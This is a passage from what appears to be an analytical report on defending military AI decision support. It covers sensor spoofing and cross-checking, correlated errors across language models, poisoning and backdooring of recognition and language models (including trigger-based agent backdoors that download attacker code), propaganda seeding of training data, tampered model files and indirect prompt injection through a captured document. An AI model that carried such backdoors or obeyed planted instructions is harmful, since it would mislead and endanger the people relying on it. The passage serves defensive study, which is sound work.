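Both limits count independent failures, and two reports can look independent when they are not. Suppose the brigade's staff think there is a 5% chance that the enemy company has left the ford. They then receive a report that it has left, and such a report is ten times as likely if the company really left as if it stayed. This factor of ten is the report's likelihood ratio. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, and each independent report multiplies the odds by its ratio:

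- Two independent reports give odds of (1/19) × 10 × 10 = 5.26, or a probability of about 84%.
- If both reports copy one source, the second adds nothing, because it would say the same thing whether the company had left or not. The odds are (1/19) × 10 = 0.53, or about 34%.

An officer who would approve crossing at the ford at 84% might well wait at 34%. The true probability stays at 34% however many copies arrive, but software that treats three copies as independent would calculate 98%.

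Staff often don't know whether one report copies another, but even a small chance matters. Suppose each source reports a departure 80% of the time when one has happened and 8% of the time when it hasn't. The probability after two matching reports then depends on the chance that the second is a copy:

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Probability that the company has left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
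| 10% | 72% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 100% | 34% |

Sources can depend on each other in several ways. Two informants may have heard the same rumour, or an AI agent's summary may come back into the system as if it were a new report. Sensors can share a weakness too. If two drones and a vehicle-mounted radar all get their positions from GPS, an enemy who shifts GPS positions in the area will make all three put a target in the same wrong place.

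Provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from, lets software count a copied report only once. The record usually begins when somebody enters the report, so it won't show that two informants heard the same story from one person. For sensors, unusually close agreement can be a sign of copying. Two independent sensors with typical errors of 100 m should match to within 5 m only about 3% of the time, so three such matches in a row would suggest that one is copying the other. An attacker who knows about this test can add random error to the copies to avoid detection.

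### Cross-checking ships off Plymouth

The most detailed test of cross-checking against attacks on AI comes from Walter and colleagues, who used recordings from an uncrewed boat. They call their method Data Fusion Cyber Resilience. Its three inputs are the camera, the radar and the ships' own AIS reports. A separate recognition model examines each input and gives every contact a confidence score between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjust the score:

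1. Multisensor validation looks for the same contact in the other inputs. A ship that broadcasts a position within radar range should also appear on the radar.
2. Position validation converts the radar position into a place in the camera picture and tests whether the two contacts are close enough to match.
3. Metadata validation compares the length and width in the AIS report with the size of the radar contact. It is meant to catch an attacker who broadcasts a false oil tanker and puts a buoy in the water to produce a radar echo.

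Each check adds a fixed amount to the score if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails. The score stays between 0 and 1. The system shows the new score to a remote operator and doesn't block the contact.

The researchers compared these scores with those of the recognition models alone. The table shows the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between a score and the correct answer (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one).

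| Test | Models alone | With cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Small changes across the whole picture | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Patch aimed at the camera model | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The cross-checks' result against patches is the most impressive, since retraining the camera model on patched images only reduced the error to 0.20. But ordinary JPEG compression, with an error of 0.20, did better than the cross-checks against small changes across the picture.

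The reduction of up to 100% that Walter and colleagues claim for spoofing applies only to a single false contact. With three, the system's average confidence in them was still 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the models alone. An operator would probably mistake many of those contacts for real ships. The error rose from 0.00 with one contact to 0.51 with three, although Walter and colleagues argue that extra contacts help the system by giving it more to compare. It seems more likely that several false AIS and radar contacts can confirm each other. The test with small changes fits this explanation, because the attack was designed to create false AIS and radar contacts together, and the cross-checks removed only about a third of the error.

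The scoring rule also partly explains the perfect zeros. The developer chooses the size of each adjustment, and the paper gives 0.3 as an example. At that setting, a contact that fails all three checks loses 0.9, which reduces almost any score to zero. A real fishing boat with no AIS and a faint radar echo could lose as much. In the test without attacks, the gap between score and truth spanned a range of 0.77, so at least one genuine contact must have ended with a score of 0.23 or lower. That is below the 0.3 minimum for the models to report a contact.

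The researchers give no false-alarm rate. They also didn't test the method against an attacker who floods the system with contacts until it slows or crashes, or against data poisoning, though they expect it to help with poisoning. The checks nearly tripled the average processing time, from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds. For the brigade, the biggest limitation is that enemy tanks don't broadcast their length and width. The metadata check could protect the map of friendly vehicles, but enemy positions would have to be verified with the other two checks.

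### Attacks on several sensors at once

Walter and colleagues assume that an attacker will find it hard to create a radar contact that matches a false AIS report. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker does produce matching false data, in this case for a self-driving car's camera and its LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Khan and Hasan added a false car or pedestrian to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data in 400 recorded street scenes. The car's software accepted the false object in 342 of them, or 85.5%. Its average confidence was 0.75 for the false cars and 0.56 for the false pedestrians.

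These false inputs were edits to data files. On a real road, the attacker would need a clear line to both sensors, a good estimate of how the car aligns them, and two devices synchronised to within about a tenth of a second. Khan and Hasan's figure shows that this fusion software had no effective defence once the two inputs matched. They report no trial with only one false input, so it is unclear how much the agreement between the sensors contributed.

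An attacker can also prevent true detections from matching. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes camouflage that shifts an object's infrared signature away from its visible outline, so that software can't pair the two. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, finds that current fusion algorithms are unprepared for attacks on raw data before the software combines it and for attacks on separate results afterwards. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) sensibly advises testers to attack the visible and infrared channels together, because success against one is little evidence of success against a system that uses both.

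A single transmitter can sometimes defeat cross-checks between drones. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated drones that check their satellite positions by measuring their distances from one another. If a spoofer shifts every drone's reported position by the same amount, the distances between the reported positions don't change, so they still match the measured ones. A detector that uses only the differences between positions can't detect the shift, because (xᵢ + c) − (xⱼ + c) = xᵢ − xⱼ for any shift c. One such detector flagged the attack 1.7% of the time, less than the 5% false-alarm rate it was set to allow.

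The same attack would work on the brigade's vehicles if they checked their positions only against each other. To detect it, at least one vehicle needs an outside reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises known landmarks. Such references can drift too, which leaves room for a slow attack. If the reference drifts by up to γ centimetres per second and the attack begins at time tₛ in a mission of length T, the slowest shift that Park and Yoo's detector could ideally notice is

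v = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T).

With a drift of 1 cm/s and an attack that starts a quarter of the way through, v is 2.7 cm/s. Noise raised it to about 4 cm/s in the simulation. If v stayed at that level for ten minutes, an attacker who kept just below it could move the whole group about 24 m unnoticed. An error of that size might make a drone hit a tree, but it would hardly affect the choice between a bridge and a ford eight kilometres apart.

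Inertial sensors offered another way to detect the attack. Park and Yoo's monitor for these sensors detected it in all 20 runs at every speed they tried, with one false alarm in ten runs without an attack. The alarm doesn't give the drones their true positions, but when some drones had outside references, the simulated swarm could recover the others' positions to within about 0.4 m. Cheap drones may not carry the equipment for either approach. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that small drones typically have too few different sensors for robust cross-checking.

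### Checks against physics and past behaviour

A false report may also contradict what vehicles can physically do. If the vehicle in the first example was 10.2 km away a minute ago and a new report places it 25.0 km away, it would have had to travel at nearly 890 km/h, so software can reject the report without consulting another sensor.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) applied this idea to AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels over about two months. The researchers flagged any position on land, any speed above 60 knots and any position more than 5 km from where a Kalman filter predicted the ship would be. The filter predicts the next position from a ship's recent movement and corrects the prediction with each new report. The researchers counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's reports in a 30-minute window failed a test. They then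 looked for places where many unrelated ships had episodes together, since a GPS spoofer affects all the ships nearby, while a broken transmitter affects only one.

The researchers found 31 such areas and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. One was a stretch of the Red Sea where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident. The same false pattern had appeared there in January. The researchers found it in stored data only after the grounding, but the finding suggests that analyzing the data live could have given a warning.

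These tests are too loose for the brigade. They don't flag shifts under 5 km, so they would miss a battalion that appears two kilometres west of its true position. A warning after 30 minutes could also come too late for a crossing before dawn. Tighter limits help only up to a point, because an attacker can spread a two-kilometre shift over an hour, which moves the reported position at 0.56 m/s, slower than a person walks.

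Radios can also be checked against their past transmissions, because every transmitter has slight hardware quirks. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a system that learns these quirks and checks whether a ship's signal comes from its usual transmitter. After 50 transmissions, it caught 88.8% of unfamiliar transmitters and wrongly flagged 5.3% of genuine ones. Soldiers could check their own side's radios the same way, but a replacement radio would be wrongly flagged until somebody registered it.

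### The price of false alarms

Because most transmitters are genuine, even a false-alarm rate of 5.3% can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 ships are impostors. The fingerprinting system would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 52 of the 990 genuine ships, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Investigating all 61 alarms at five minutes each would take about five hours.

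Strict thresholds reduce this work but miss more attacks. When Raymaker and colleagues ran their tests on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the median share of ships flagged was below 0.1%, and no port exceeded 1%. The same strictness also greatly lowers the count of affected ships. In the Gulf of Mexico, 13 ships met the strict standard in the peak month, while 1,196 had at least one report that failed a test. The true number probably lies between the two. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *SeaSpoofFinder* and found that harmless faults, such as gaps in the data, could still pass their filters where traffic was dense.

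An alarm is worth checking when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss from acting on false data and c is the loss from checking. If driving into an ambush would be 50 times as bad as delaying the crossing to send a scout, the brigade should check any alarm with more than a 2% chance of being real. A one-in-seven chance is far above that threshold.

This rule assumes that someone is free to check. Two tired captains can't investigate 61 alarms before dawn, so they need a way to rank them. Alarms about reports that the recommendation depends on should come first. If the ford would still rank first without the radar track, doubts about that track can wait. The enemy can also trigger alarms with easily produced false contacts, either to take up the staff's time or to make a reliable sensor look broken.

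### A second opinion from another AI model

A brigade could run two or three different AI models on the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them with different designs. A command that buys the best model from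 each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

If two models are both wrong and choose at random, they disagree 67% of the time, which reveals the problem. With the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured, they disagree only 40% of the time.

The comparison with random choice may exaggerate the overlap, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for each model's preferences among the wrong options and still found signs of shared errors between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the result was based on only 12 shared wrong answers and was not statistically significant.

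Majority voting can even be less accurate than the best single source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models in the group may explain part of the gap, but if errors were independent, a vote among 15 decent models should correct most of them.

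All three studies used exam-style questions, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. An enemy who deliberately looks for a shared weakness could make the models fail together more often. The RAND attack is some evidence of this for image recognition, since it was developed on a substitute model and also worked against a target with a different design.

Two models that read the same false report can reach the same wrong conclusion even if both reason correctly. If the report says that an enemy company has left a ford, for example, both may sensibly rank that ford as the best place to cross. A second model that used only video and radar data would be more useful, because its agreement would give an officer evidence about conditions at the ford as well as about the first model's reasoning.

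### One consistent story in every channel

The main objection to cross-checking is that a competent deceiver gives every channel the same story. The Allies did this on a huge scale before the Normandy landings to point German commanders towards Calais. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the Germans believed to be their agent in Britain, worked for British intelligence and sent the Germans reports from 27 invented sub-agents. These looked like many sources to German intelligence, but they count as one in the dependence calculation above.

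Other channels supported the story. Radio operators sent messages for a mostly fictitious army group, and dummy landing craft sat in harbours in south-east England. Bombers attacked targets around Calais as well as in Normandy. On the night of the landings, aircraft dropped strips of metal foil over the Channel in a slowly advancing pattern, which looked on German radar like a fleet heading for a different part of the coast. A German analyst who compared agents' reports, intercepted radio traffic and radar would have found them broadly consistent.

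Supporters of cross-checking reply that it makes deception much harder. The Allies spent months preparing theirs and had advantages few attackers have. They controlled Germany's spies in Britain, their fighters kept most German reconnaissance aircraft away, and they could read enough secret German messages to tell whether the deception was working. An enemy company at a ford has a few hours and much less equipment. If it has a 50% chance of deceiving each of the brigade's four sources, and has to deceive each one separately, its chance of deceiving all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

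The figure of 50% is invented, and the multiplication is invalid if one action can deceive several sources. The argument is therefore convincing when the sources have little in common, but weak when a dozen sensors all rely on GPS. It is also weaker against a large state that has prepared for years, as the Germans learned.

The brigade can make deception harder by adding a source at the last minute. An enemy prepared for a daytime camera may not be prepared for a thermal camera at night or two scouts on foot. Staff can also look for evidence that should exist if the report is true and would be hard to fake. A company that left yesterday should have made fresh tracks on the road out and should be using fuel somewhere else. The planning agent's third option, to wait and send a second drone, ranked last because it was slow, but the delay may be worth accepting if a single deception could have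 fooled all the other sources.

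## Poisoned training data and tampered models

A second drone helps the brigade only if the software that reads its video is sound. Both drones send their video to the same object-recognition model, and an enemy may have corrupted that model a year earlier, either by poisoning its training data or by altering the finished file. The model could then miss a tank on the night of the crossing, even if the drones, radios and staff all work properly.

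### Three aims of data poisoning

Developers train a recognition model on thousands of pictures with labels such as "tank" or "lorry". Data poisoning corrupts this training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks by the attacker's goal.

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. The attacker might swap the labels on a few thousand pictures, so that the model becomes worse at recognizing tanks. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, cites research in which poisoning 3% of the training data caused an 11% drop in accuracy. Testers have a good chance of noticing a drop like that, so this attack suits an attacker who doesn't mind being found out.

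Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on one input or a small group of inputs, such as pictures of a particular type of bridge-laying vehicle. The attacker doesn't have to falsify any labels. In a method called feature collision, the attacker slightly alters pictures of lorries so that the model's internal representation of them resembles that of the target vehicle. The pictures are still correctly labelled "lorry", so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. After training, the model tends to label the target vehicle a lorry too.

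A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The enemy can add the trigger to any vehicle after training, whereas targeted poisoning works only on targets chosen beforehand. Zhao and colleagues explain that large networks can memorise a few odd examples with little effect on anything else, so a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one.

### One marking on a turret

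Suppose a contractor trains the brigade's recognition model on 200,000 pictures, some bought from an outside supplier. The enemy has slipped 400 pictures into the supplier's collection, each showing a tank with a yellow diamond on the turret and labelled "lorry". They make up 0.2% of the training data. The model learns to recognise tanks, but it also learns that a yellow diamond means "lorry", because that rule reduces its error on those pictures.

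The army then tests the model on 5,000 new pictures, and it labels 96% correctly. No picture contains a yellow diamond, so a clean model would have scored about the same. The score is good evidence of how the model handles similar pictures, but the model might still miss every tank marked with a diamond. Even if five marked tanks had been among the pictures, missing them all would have lowered the score by only 0.1 percentage points, which looks like ordinary error.

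Testers who looked for a trigger by painting markings on tanks would need 2,000 combinations for each type of vehicle to cover 20 shapes, 10 colours and 10 positions, and the enemy might have chosen two fuel drums at an odd angle instead. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also lists visual patterns too faint for people to notice as triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task, rather than anything in the input. Such a model could pass every test at the factory and start to misbehave after the army's own engineers had adapted it.

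A backdoor trigger may also work better than a printed patch when viewed from the air. The patch's fine detail blurs at a distance, but an attacker who trains the model to respond to a trigger can choose a large, plain shape.

### The 250-document study

The brigade's planning agent runs on a language model, which first learns from a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page may be able to influence the model. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million,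 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random word fragments. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly worse writing.

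The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, but had a similar effect on both.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, and a headquarters would notice it at once. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Earlier researchers found such behaviour harder to plant. ExecutiveGov's claim to its defence readers that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size" goes beyond the evidence.

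Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, their trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of a model with 8 billion parameters, which then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

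### Backdoors that survive later training

The follow-up *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses both gaps. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text of three small models, then put each model through three stages of clean training to produce an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server when it read a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of an AI company. The table shows, for models with 0.1% of their pretraining text poisoned, the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

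| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so an ordinary capability test would not reveal the backdoor. The file-path trigger worked just as well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned text. A folder named after a brigade could also be a trigger, and soldiers would then activate the backdoor themselves by using that folder.

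The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Poisoned documents didn't have to show an agent obeying the trigger. The ones written as ordinary prose are hard to filter because they look like millions of other technical notes.

The 92.7% figure requires only one success in 32 attempts, so an average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce it. The dependable command also took far more poisoned documents than the 250 that can plant gibberish. Hu and colleagues count 2,500 at one two-hundredth of this poisoning rate, which implies about 500,000 at the full rate. With only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

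A closed military network should also stop the agent from reaching the attacker's server. A backdoor that moved the ford to the top of a ranking would work without a connection. However, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor would last as well if it had to produce behaviour more complicated than a fixed string.

One study found that models became easier to poison as they grew. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted hidden opinions through fine-tuning data and found that the share of poisoned examples mattered, not the number. *A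 Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on model size and on how far training has progressed. The near-constant number of poisoned examples reported in 2025 is therefore probably not a general law, which makes 250 examples unreliable as a safety threshold.

### From a web comment to a training set

A document published online may never reach a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds that a comment planted under a web page would do so. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive on which many developers train their models, and found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about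 190,000 to get 250 comments into the training set.

An attacker can see which pages have comment sections and skip the rest, so on the same figures, about 6,300 pages with open comment sections would be enough. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither paper shows that 250 texts as short as a comment can plant a backdoor.

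### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counted 150 sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, cites a figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network may be meant to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Leaked plans from a separate Russian operation support the idea that somebody wants chatbots to do this. The plans include reference websites built for AI developers to scrape, according to Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

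The best evidence on whether attempts to poison training data work comes from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found roughly 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network in the Common Crawl web archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier, though this is tiny compared with the 2 billion or so items in each monthly release. The lab also gave a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the model could not reproduce articles from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model learns a text. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test shows that Russian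 propaganda can enter a model but doesn't show that the Pravda network's articles have done so.

Tests of finished chatbots seem to contradict each other. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that audit for using obscure prompts and for including in its count answers that flagged a claim as false. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that a German broadcaster found such citations for 2 of 30 queries. Yet GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two newer models repeated contested or false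 Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately asked about data voids, which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Alyukov and colleagues also got nearly all their Pravda citations from very narrow questions. They conclude that chatbots repeat such sites because they can find no better sources, not because Russia has corrupted the models.

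The sources that AI search assistants cite can also vary by language. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from AI search assistants during the Latvian election campaign. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants search the web. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts exposure in the European Union at 500,000 or more answers a month, but this is a rough guess based on surveys and search trends.

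Most of this evidence is about web search, so a headquarters with no internet connection would avoid that risk. It would still depend on what its model learned in training, and the US Department of Defense already offers commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. There is little evidence so far that the Pravda network has changed what those models learn in training. A brigade's questions would be a good test, though, because they cover village roads and small bridges that few reliable sources describe.

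### Altered files, libraries and updates

An attacker who can alter the finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. A model file is mostly a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it that a few thousand have been changed. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the result to a public model library under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Some file formats can also contain program code that runs as soon as software loads the model, so the attacker may control the computer before anyone uses the model. Newer formats prevent this by storing only numbers.

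The model also relies on other people's code to resize pictures, do arithmetic and read databases. In December 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency-mining program into four releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for object detection. Users noticed the extra load on their computers. A stealthier attacker could have changed the resizing code to blur vehicles with a certain marking. The model file would have stayed intact and passed every check.

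Update channels attract attackers because users expect to install what arrives. In 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from the US software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers had installed it. The company's signature on the update was valid because the attackers had altered the software before the company signed it. An attacker can also resend a genuine old version that has a known flaw. Its signature is valid too, so the installer must also check the version number and reject any version older than the one installed.

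### What each defence proves

In 2025 the US cyber agency CISA, with US and foreign partners, issued guidance on AI data security that treats data as part of the AI supply chain at every stage of a system's life. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, CISA and its partners advise organisations to verify the provenance of data when they collect it and to carry out quality checks.

A provenance record shows where a picture came from and who has changed it, if the people who made the entries were honest. In the brigade's case, it would show that all 400 pictures with diamonds came from one supplier. The record wouldn't reveal the backdoor, but once anyone suspected the supplier, the contractor could use it to find and remove everything the supplier had sold.

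Signing uses a fingerprint, a short number that software calculates from the whole file. Changing a single value in the model changes the fingerprint. The signer uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the key was used to sign this exact file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the file was clean when it was signed. If the contractor signs the model after training it on the 400 poisoned pictures, every copy in the army will contain the backdoor and still pass the check.

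An inventory lists a system's components and their versions, including libraries, datasets and any existing models that developers built on. It does not show whether a component is safe, but it helps organisations find compromised components quickly. After the Ultralytics attack, an organisation with a good inventory could search for four version numbers instead of inspecting every computer. The inventory may omit the most important item, the web pages a model learned from, because AI companies rarely publish them.

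Filtering removes suspicious items before training, but the remaining data may still contain poisoned items that the filter doesn't recognise. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports catching an average of 98.44% of poisoned items in tests on models that handle images and text, while wrongly flagging 5.38% of clean ones. At those rates, about six of the 400 poisoned pictures would remain, which might well be too few to plant the backdoor, and the contractor would lose some 10,700 clean pictures.

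Other poisoned data is much harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Most filter settings caught none, and the best still missed the majority. In another example, Draganov and colleagues told a model to admire the United Kingdom while it wrote short answers to everyday questions, then deleted every answer that detectably referred to the country. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. None of 11 defences reliably stopped the attack, even when the filter had a full description of it. However, most of the team's datasets were entirely poisoned, which few attackers could arrange.

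Scanning examines the finished model for signs of a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. If one model in 100 had such a backdoor, a clear scan would reduce the chance that a given model had one to about one in 800. These results apply only to fixed-output backdoors and to models of up to 14 billion parameters.

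Scanners can also give partial warnings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to a hidden trigger, but none activated the hidden behavior, so an analyst would have to work out the exact trigger. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning a model sometimes revealed their attack, but less often when a password hid it.

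Retraining can mean training the existing model further on clean data or training a new one from scratch on trusted data. Further training takes little compute, but the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study survived three stages of it. Specialised methods do better; *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Training from scratch gives the strongest assurance, because images left out of the training data can't influence the new model. That assurance depends on correctly judging that the remaining data and the training software are clean.

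### Commercial models or national ones

A state has to control a model's data and training if it wants to retrain the model or even know what it learned. In *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) argue that armed forces need such control over data, models and suppliers, and warn that states without it risk losing control to foreign or corporate actors. They also want forces to remain able to work with their allies' systems. Their framework concerns AI for cyber security and doesn't include a cost comparison.

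Meta said that training Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, took about 31 million hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, one run would cost about $62 million before salaries, data and failed attempts. A defence ministry could pay this to retrain a model, but probably not every time a scanner raised an alarm.

A commercial developer spreads the cost of a model over many customers, so the army gets a more capable model for less money. Those customers also find faults by using it. But the army usually can't inspect the training data, and if the company keeps the model's parameters secret, the army can't run many of the scans for tampering either. The company can also change the model in an update or withdraw it.

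A state that controls its own model can choose every source of training data, hold the signing keys and decide when to retrain. But the model will probably be weaker, and fewer people will test it. A ministry that trains on Common Crawl also takes in the same pages from the Pravda network as everyone else unless it removes them. TildeOpen's developers excluded the network and other domains under EU sanctions.

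A state can also download an open model and run it on its own computers. It can then scan the model file and refuse updates, but someone else chose the training data. DFRLab considers open models especially exposed to poisoning because their developers more often use public web crawls without rigorous filtering.

The right choice is probably different for each of the brigade's two models. An army can afford to train a recognition model on its own pictures, and would rather not share them anyway. For the planning agent, it may have to accept a language model whose training it can't check, and limit what the agent can do in case someone has planted a trigger.

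## Instructions hidden in data, and limits on a deceived agent

Limits on the planning agent matter even if nobody has tampered with its model, because an enemy can also deceive the agent through the text it reads. Suppose a patrol finds a logistics order in an abandoned enemy vehicle, and a clerk scans it into the brigade's intelligence database. Most of the order is genuine, but the enemy wrote one paragraph for a machine to read. That paragraph leads the planning agent to rank the ford above the bridge.

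In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in data that the model reads, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types them to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a civilian example of the indirect form, in which a phishing email gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

An ordinary program that looks up a name in a database can send the command and the name separately, so the database won't run a command that someone has hidden in the name. A language model has no separate channel for data, so it calculates what comes next from the developer's rules, the captain's request and the captured order together.

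Developers mark where each part begins and ends and train the model to give the captain's request priority over a document. This priority is a learned tendency, so it usually holds but can fail on wording the training did not cover. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that such markers help but "do not create cryptographic separation".

Developers can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because it has to understand those instructions to do its job. If an enemy logistics order directs a fuel company to a crossroads by midnight, the planning agent should treat that as evidence of where the company will be. An order from the brigade's own division may look much the same, but the agent's plan should comply with it. The orders differ in who wrote them and for whom, which the words alone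 may not reveal.

### Actions, leaks and bad advice

The planted paragraph could make the agent take an unauthorised action, such as merging the radar track at the ford with one near the bridge. It could make the agent leak data, for example by copying the brigade's positions into a message that leaves the headquarters. Or it could distort the recommendation, so that the agent ranks the ford first without doing anything forbidden.

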